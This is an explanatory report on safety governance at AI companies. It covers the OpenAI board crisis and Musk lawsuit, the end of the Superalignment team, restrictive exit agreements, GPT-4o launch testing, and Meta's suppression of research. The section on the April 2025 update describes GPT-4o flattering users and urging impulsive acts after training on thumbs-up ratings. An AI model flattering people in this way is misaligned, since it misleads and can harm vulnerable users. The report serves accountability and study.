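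Newspapers and the public could easily read this as an acquittal. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) encouraged that reading, although the article specified that the review had cleared Altman of wrongdoing that would have mandated dismissal. Misconduct can justify dismissal without requiring it, so WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with Altman having misled the directors several times, and also with his having misled them about nothing important.

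The summary does not vindicate the old board either. Directors with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive on grounds that later turn out to be weak. WilmerHale also found that the November announcement had accurately stated the directors' reasons, which means they sincerely thought Altman had not been candid but does not establish that they were right. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor told reporters the review had found the old board "acted in good faith".

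The summary also ruled out several motives for the dismissal, including concerns about product safety or security and about the pace of development. This seems to conflict with a memo that accused Altman of lying about a safety board, but the directors could have objected to the lie without thinking that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, and WilmerHale may have counted such an objection as a matter of trust. McCauley's testimony fits this explanation, as she connected the growing doubts about the nonprofit's oversight with a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". OpenAI did not disclose which of Altman's statements the directors had stopped believing, so a reader who had only the summary could wrongly conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dispute.

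After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat on the board. It elected three more directors, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. In May 2024 it formed the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers later grew. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

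### What the jury decided

Musk sued over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the court to order the return of more than $130 billion to the nonprofit and remove Altman and Brockman from the board.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

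The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and its verdict did not address who had told the truth in 2023. It never weighed the merits of his claims, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. It also did not rule on either the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

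The witnesses' accounts still conflict on some points. Sutskever, for instance, recalled that other directors had favoured a merger with Anthropic. Toner publicly disputed this, according to Marketing AI Institute.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* reported that the case was going to appeal.

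### The case for bringing Altman back

The old board expected OpenAI's employees to accept the overnight removal of their chief executive with very little explanation. It accused him of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, thought the justification inadequate. The directors had not put their concerns to Altman or completed an inquiry, so they had not tested the second-hand parts of the memo. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

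People who worked with Altman every day also opposed the dismissal, while the independent directors saw the company mostly from outside. If the staff had carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft, they would probably have built much the same systems there, without a nonprofit board overseeing them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have concluded that taking Altman back was less dangerous.

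The letter is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty. The people who signed it wanted Altman back, but most of them had no way of knowing what he had told the directors. Most could not have read Sutskever's memo either, because he had shown it to nobody at OpenAI outside the board except possibly Murati. Those who owned shares also stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

Murati, who was in a better position to judge, thought that Altman had deceived her and others but still wanted him to stay. Her view is consistent with everything in WilmerHale's summary, and it suggests that the directors may have been right to doubt Altman's candour but wrong to dismiss him as they did.

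## OpenAI, 2024: exit agreements and the end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 but stayed at the company until May 2024. Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In the same few days, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been making former employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and keeping shares they had already earned, which was one reason such criticism was so rare.

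### A fifth of the computing power

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to prepare for systems so much smarter than humans that nobody could supervise them reliably. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

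The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on huge amounts of computing power to do the rest of the work. It first needed reasons to trust such a system, so the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

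OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Compute is computing power, and researchers at every large AI developer compete for it. The pledge covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Leike described the pledge in the same terms that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The compute was for work on superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI expected to involve many teams, and the pledge set no yearly minimum. OpenAI could therefore turn down most of the Superalignment team's requests in the first year and still claim to be on course.

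One person from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the compute it had promised. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Neither gave figures, so outsiders cannot calculate how far OpenAI fell short of its pledge.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

When Sutskever left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial. Leike at first announced only that he had resigned. On 17 May he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and had reached "a breaking point". He wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models.

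Leike ran the team, so he is a good witness to its shortage of compute. His wider charge about safety culture is harder to assess, because he did not name a product OpenAI should have held back or a warning executives overruled. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman pointed to OpenAI's safety framework and its work on GPT-4, and said they would delay releases if safety required it, but they did not mention the 20% of compute promised to the team.

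John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated team, and the remaining members moved to other research groups. By one outside count, seven safety researchers had left OpenAI in six months. They included Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed in April for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Some people outside the company did not regret the team's end, because they thought its methods were unpromising and OpenAI could spend the money better elsewhere.

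OpenAI later closed two more groups concerned with the long-term effects of its technology. It closed the AGI Readiness team in 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. That month, Future Humanism (2026) described a series of departures by safety staff across the industry.

Platformer had already noticed a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, then break up the team and announce that its work is now everyone's job. Breaking up the team can be a way to end the work without saying so, but it can also be sensible, since safety specialists who sit with the engineers building a model may have more influence than a separate group that nobody consults. To tell which happened at OpenAI, outsiders would need to know whether the researchers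 kept their projects and compute after they moved.

### The exit agreement, clause by clause

Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in "profit participation units", the company's version of shares, than in salary. Under their joining papers, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. That phrase normally means a promise to drop legal claims, and hardly anyone gave the line much thought. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May what the release actually contained.

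The exit agreement's non-disparagement clause banned signers from criticizing OpenAI for life, even on the basis of public information. A former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor might have broken it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a forum about AI risk, traces the practice back to at least 2017. It adds that signers took on unlimited personal liability for harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. Employees had separately promised to keep trade secrets, so the clause was not needed to protect them.

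A second clause barred signers from acknowledging that the agreement existed, so job applicants could not learn about it from former employees.

The short deadline for signing made it hard to get advice. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the onboarding documents allowed 60. One departing employee asked for another week, but an OpenAI representative refused. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

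OpenAI could use vested equity to pressure employees, either by cancelling their units or by stopping them from selling. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could sell only in tender offers, which were occasional sales that it organised. After one former employee refused to sign the exit agreement and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he would be shut out of future sales. He would have kept the units but might never have been able to sell them. Company documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

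A court probably would not have upheld the whole agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees equity they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Separate rules void clauses that stop people from reporting wrongdoing to regulators. But to test the agreement, a former employee would have had to risk a lawsuit against a company worth about $80 billion.

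### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. His OpenAI equity units made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He could keep them if he signed the exit agreement, which would bar him from ever criticising the company. He expected to lose them if he refused, but he would then be free to criticise OpenAI as long as he did not reveal its confidential information.

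Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he risked losing about 85% of his family's wealth. A person close to the company told Vox that they knew of nobody who had refused before him.

Kokotajlo's case also weakens OpenAI's main defence, that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If almost everyone signs because of a threat, the company never has to carry it out. Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units in the end. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. But he had refused to sign a month earlier, without that assurance.

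### What the executives knew

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first story. He wrote that the exit papers should never have contained the provision, that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have known. He said staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted.

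On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents with executives' signatures on them.

| Document | Who signed it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity (April 2023) | Altman | Cancellation of vested units if a leaver does not sign a release within 60 days; company control over who may sell |
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | A statement that leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
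| Exit agreement with the non-disparagement clause | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Promises of silence in return for vested equity |

Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. They prove that he approved the terms, but he may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by their lawyers. He may also have known that the power existed but not that staff were using it to threaten people. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether his signature contradicted his apology.

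Kwon's signature on the separation letter is harder to explain away, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. He said OpenAI had noticed the problem about a month before the story appeared. Neither he nor Altman said that anyone had told former employees during that month that their equity was safe.

At first Altman invited worried former staff to contact him individually, which meant that anyone who wanted to criticise him had to ask him for permission. After the documents came out, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

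Some people doubted that the message had reached everyone, since anybody still bound by the old terms could not say so. The forum post's title refers to a workaround named after the canaries miners used to detect gas. People who are free to speak say so publicly, and readers can wonder whether the others are still bound. The method produces false alarms, because most people never comment in public on a former employer. OpenAI also did not promise that critics could always sell their units. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, and that the company did not expect this to change.

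### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

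- not to ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous route for concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- to let staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last is the most contentious. Saunders's *My Perspective on "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. On this view, an employee might as a last resort publish a memo about a disputed launch, but not the design of the model. A company could object that details of its safeguards would help attackers even if they were useless to competitors. It could also object that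 an angry employee would decide whether the other routes had failed. The signatories partly met this second objection by accepting that staff should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists.

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It already had an anonymous hotline, but the signatories had asked for a way to raise concerns outside the company as well.

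Platformer found the charges against OpenAI thin. The only specific complaint it found from Kokotajlo in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Microsoft later admitted that its tests in India had used GPT-4, so its denial was a poor reason to dismiss his complaint. Confidentiality agreements may also explain why the signatories gave so little detail, as Platformer acknowledged, but that possibility alone doesn't make their allegations more credible.

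### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers also filed a formal complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and included copies of the documents. They followed it with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024. The Washington Post (2024) made the letter public on 13 July.

The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to give up the rewards US law offers to successful whistleblowers. The SEC could check these claims against the wording of the agreements. The whistleblowers acknowledged that OpenAI appeared to be reforming its terms, but they still wanted a penalty. They pointed out that in 2015 the SEC had sanctioned KBR, an engineering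 company, over similar language even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to speak to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He set a deadline of 15 August. Any such requests could suggest that employees did not believe the law already allowed them to report.

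The SEC appears never to have announced an outcome. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may never have opened one, or it may have opened one that is still under way or has since closed.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

The revelations about OpenAI led people to ask about other companies, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Neel Nanda, who signed the open letter, had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. In 2024 he disclosed that he had signed a "concealed non-disparagement" clause with the company in return for cash.

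He had no equity to lose and did not feel that Anthropic had threatened him. Even so, he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money. His case suggests that a company can quite easily buy silence from departing employees who have nothing in particular to say yet. Anthropic released him when he asked.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then said online that the company had never tied such clauses to vested equity but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had decided that this practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause.

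One critic replied that the agreements he had seen clearly told people never to reveal the clause. Nanda's word "concealed" fits that account better than McCandlish's. In a follow-up, McCandlish said that everyone was now free to say they had signed, even if a non-disclosure agreement had previously prevented it. He added that Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, for instance under mutual agreements.

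Defenders of such clauses argue that a company cannot easily answer a bitter former employee without exposing private matters or inviting a lawsuit, so it pays the employee not to criticize it, and that anyone can turn the money down. These are fair points about ordinary severance, and they explain why Anthropic's practice was much milder than OpenAI's. They are less convincing when the employee's job was to look for dangers to the public. Anthropic's safety policy now rules out such clauses where they could deter public safety warnings.

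### Leaving and speaking in 2026

Several researchers have since left OpenAI and Anthropic and spoken about their departures to very large audiences. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

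Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in an essay in *The New York Times* that she was resigning over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not let them influence answers. Hitzig feared that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026).

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Anthropic employees' shares begin to vest after six months, and he left after four. He gave up shares he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked shares he already owned.

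David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security.

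Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, Hitzig and Robinson could hardly have published these essays without risking their equity. People who leave these companies now seem much freer to give their opinions, but they may not be freer to share evidence, because ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover test results and internal memos. Hitzig was criticising a product that OpenAI had announced, and Robinson's argument about trial and error does not depend on any secret document. A former employee who wanted to show that executives had ignored a particular warning would face a greater legal risk.

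A resignation does not by itself show that a company suppressed anything. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. People also leave for better offers, or because they are tired. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists prominent departures from OpenAI in 2026, including the chief revenue, operating and marketing officers as well as the heads of ethics and safety systems. Evidence of suppression would have to show what someone warned about, who received the warning and what the recipient did to stop it going further. Leike came closer to this than most by describing a dispute with OpenAI's leaders and a shortage of compute, but he did not claim that anyone had silenced him.

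Current employees have more to lose by speaking out than people who have already resigned. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a public reply and said that the company had no plan yet. A senior scientist can probably speak this openly at less risk than a junior tester.

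## OpenAI's launch reviews of GPT-4o, 2024 to 2025

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after the company launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. The model had passed OpenAI's checks, which included a review under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to test models for catastrophic risks. Some of the staff involved complained that they had to rush the tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had also passed its checks, but the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

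### How OpenAI clears a release

The framework covers every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that OpenAI plans to release. It covers a smaller update only if the change could plausibly make the model dangerous in a way existing safeguards don't address.

Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, staff begin with automated tests of whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. They test a variant of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, they choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

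The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has reached High or Critical capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. The group can end the review if the scores are low. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model.

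Before OpenAI releases a model rated High under its Preparedness Framework, staff write a second report. It describes how a malicious user, or the model acting alone, could cause severe harm, and how well each safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group then advises the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model. The board can reverse that decision. In the framework's first version, OpenAI promised to send directors the relevant documents automatically, but the 2025 version omits this promise.

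That first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was the one in force when GPT-4o launched.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
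| Condition for release | A rating of medium or below with safeguards in place | For a High model, safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, executives and board | Before each release that the framework covers |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |

In the first version, staff were to test the model with and without safeguards, and OpenAI could release it if the rating with safeguards was low enough. OpenAI later called this method flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately. That should make weak safeguards easier to find. But it also replaces a fixed limit with the advisory group's judgement that the remaining risk is small enough.

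OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive".

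The 2025 version of the framework seems to remain in force while OpenAI rewrites it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, used its thresholds to rate a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It is unclear who now does the testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

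### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush tests of the model to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three anonymous sources. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

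A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. In April he had agreed with executives, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

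OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. The company and its critics agree that the process took a single week, but not on whether that was enough.

OpenAI published the results in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. On the advisory group's recommendation, it rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three dangers. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall, the top rating at which OpenAI allowed a release.

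Most of the scores gave little cause for alarm. Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking puzzles and 1% of professional-level ones. It failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without help. Its articles on political topics were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

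These results support OpenAI's claim that limiting testing to a week did not lead it to release a model it should have rated high risk. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety process as an afterthought the first time it mattered. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, because executives could have kept the launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it depended on the testers and the advisory group recognising a problem within days.

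External testers continued working until late June, after the model's launch in May. The last phase of their testing covered the voice feature, which OpenAI had held back in May, so the delay was less serious than it looks. Outside organisations checked the model's capacity for autonomous action only after the launch.

The system card also reports that some people in early tests talked to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." None of the four ratings covered this behavior. OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but said it would study emotional reliance further.

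### The flattering update of April 2025

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes how an update to GPT-4o made this tendency much worse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by rewarding answers that score well on measures including correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, staff added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked useful separately, had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who also blamed the standing instructions the model received at launch.

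The updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have encouraged someone who had drafted a furious resignation letter to send it.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update before launch, and gave them very different weight.

| Evidence | What it showed | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good results | As support for launching |
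| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | As its main reason for launching |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy | Considered it, then launched anyway |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse | No failure that OpenAI has reported | As a check that could block the launch |
| Research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users | Not yet part of launch reviews | Not at all |

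OpenAI said it had considered whether to withhold a GPT-4o update solely because of testers' "subjective flags", when the update had done well in automated tests and a user trial. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It did not say who made the decision or how many testers had objected. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trial over the "vibe checks", OpenAI's nickname for hands-on testing.

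OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed its launch rules, promising to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Staff could block a launch because of their impressions from using the model, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its reviews and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It did not specify how strong testers' doubts would have to be to block a launch, or who would judge them.

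This was a milder failure than overriding an explicit safety warning. Some of the testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and OpenAI's account does not mention anyone calling the update dangerous. The lack of a launch test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while" and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

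### The families' lawsuits

Families have sued OpenAI over suicides and other deaths they link to GPT-4o. Complaints described in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week because Altman wanted to launch a day before Google presented its Gemini model. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, added a similar allegation to their suit in October 2025, and OpenAI responded by listing safeguards such as referrals to crisis hotlines, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025). OpenAI denies the Raines' claims and argues that Adam's "misuse" and unauthorised use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge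 ordered that 13 such cases be coordinated, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. In August, another judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, an early procedural step described in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight US states filed their own suits in October, also alleging insufficient safety testing, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

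### What the tests left out

The Preparedness tests in May 2024 covered weapons, hacking, autonomy and political persuasion, so more time for them would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o responds to a person in despair. To show that better testing would have prevented a death, the families will need to identify a test that OpenAI should have run but did not.

OpenAI says that its staff ran the usual checks on the April 2025 update and that it still released a faulty model. A review can include all the usual checks and still miss a fault if the decision depends on measurements and nobody measures what the testers noticed. The checkers in the hypothetical water-plant case had the same problem when they reran a test of short conversations.

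The Preparedness Framework was little help with sycophancy. The new version, which OpenAI had published nine days before the rollout, tracks a danger only if, among other things, the harm is immediate or impossible to prevent once it has begun. Emotional dependence usually builds slowly, and a company can withdraw the model that encourages it. Keeping persuasion on the list of tracked dangers would probably have made no difference, because the 2024 tests measured whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions, and a flattering model can do harm by agreeing with the opinions people already have.

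The user trial's good result had another weakness as evidence against the testers' doubts. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and such ratings were also among the measures it used in trials. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well in a trial that measured approval.

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend from the position of the people who made it. An analysis on Interconnects AI points out that odd models are common in AI development and hard to diagnose, and that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check. If managers cancelled every update that a few testers found strange, they would also cancel many good ones.

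OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, rather than launching or cancelling it, while staff worked out what the testers had noticed. For instance, staff could have described a series of bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each version praised the plans.

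## Meta: control of safety research and an enforced severance agreement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs researchers to study how its products affect people. In September 2025, a group of current and former researchers accused the company of suppressing evidence that children were being harmed in virtual reality (VR). Six months earlier, Meta had asked a private arbitrator to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. Both disputes concern social media and VR more than AI models, but Meta is also a large AI developer, and court filings show in unusual detail how it enforced Wynn-Williams's severance agreement.

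### The researchers' disclosures

Users of Meta's VR headsets can meet and talk to strangers in shared virtual rooms. Cayce Savage, who worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023, led research on the safety of young people in these products. Jason Sattizahn was a researcher at the company for more than six years. Both testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025, the day after *The Washington Post* published their group's allegations. Sattizahn thanked five other current and former researchers who took part in the disclosure (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

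The group supplied internal documents, and senators quoted some of them in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Senator Blackburn's office published, they cite a whistleblower's complaint that nobody was researching which harms, such as bullying and grooming, young people faced in VR. Researchers also had explicit guidance not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

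In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal said the documents described a "social issues" protocol that labelled suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking as sensitive topics and restricted research on them. He said monitors from the legal department routinely altered or blocked work on teenagers' safety, and that in one study they demanded the destruction of data about children who had been solicited for sex. Senator Marsha Blackburn quoted an employee who had written in 2017, "We have a child problem, and it's probably time to talk about it." Another employee estimated that more than 80% of the users in one virtual room were underage.

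Most of this is the senators' description of the documents, and Blackburn and Blumenthal used the hearing to promote their own bill on children's online safety. The witnesses had first-hand knowledge. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) said Meta was "uninterested in listening to their users or in prioritizing their safety". Lawyers reportedly told her to make sure her work did not put the company "at risk".

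According to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta rated Sattizahn as exceeding expectations in his March 2023 performance review, then dismissed him six months after he told his managers that October that the company was breaking the US law on children's online privacy. The timing is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. In a statement to Fox News, it said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its VR division, "on issues including youth safety and well-being". Sattizahn called the company's public responses "dishonest, at best" in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), and Savage also rejected them in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025).

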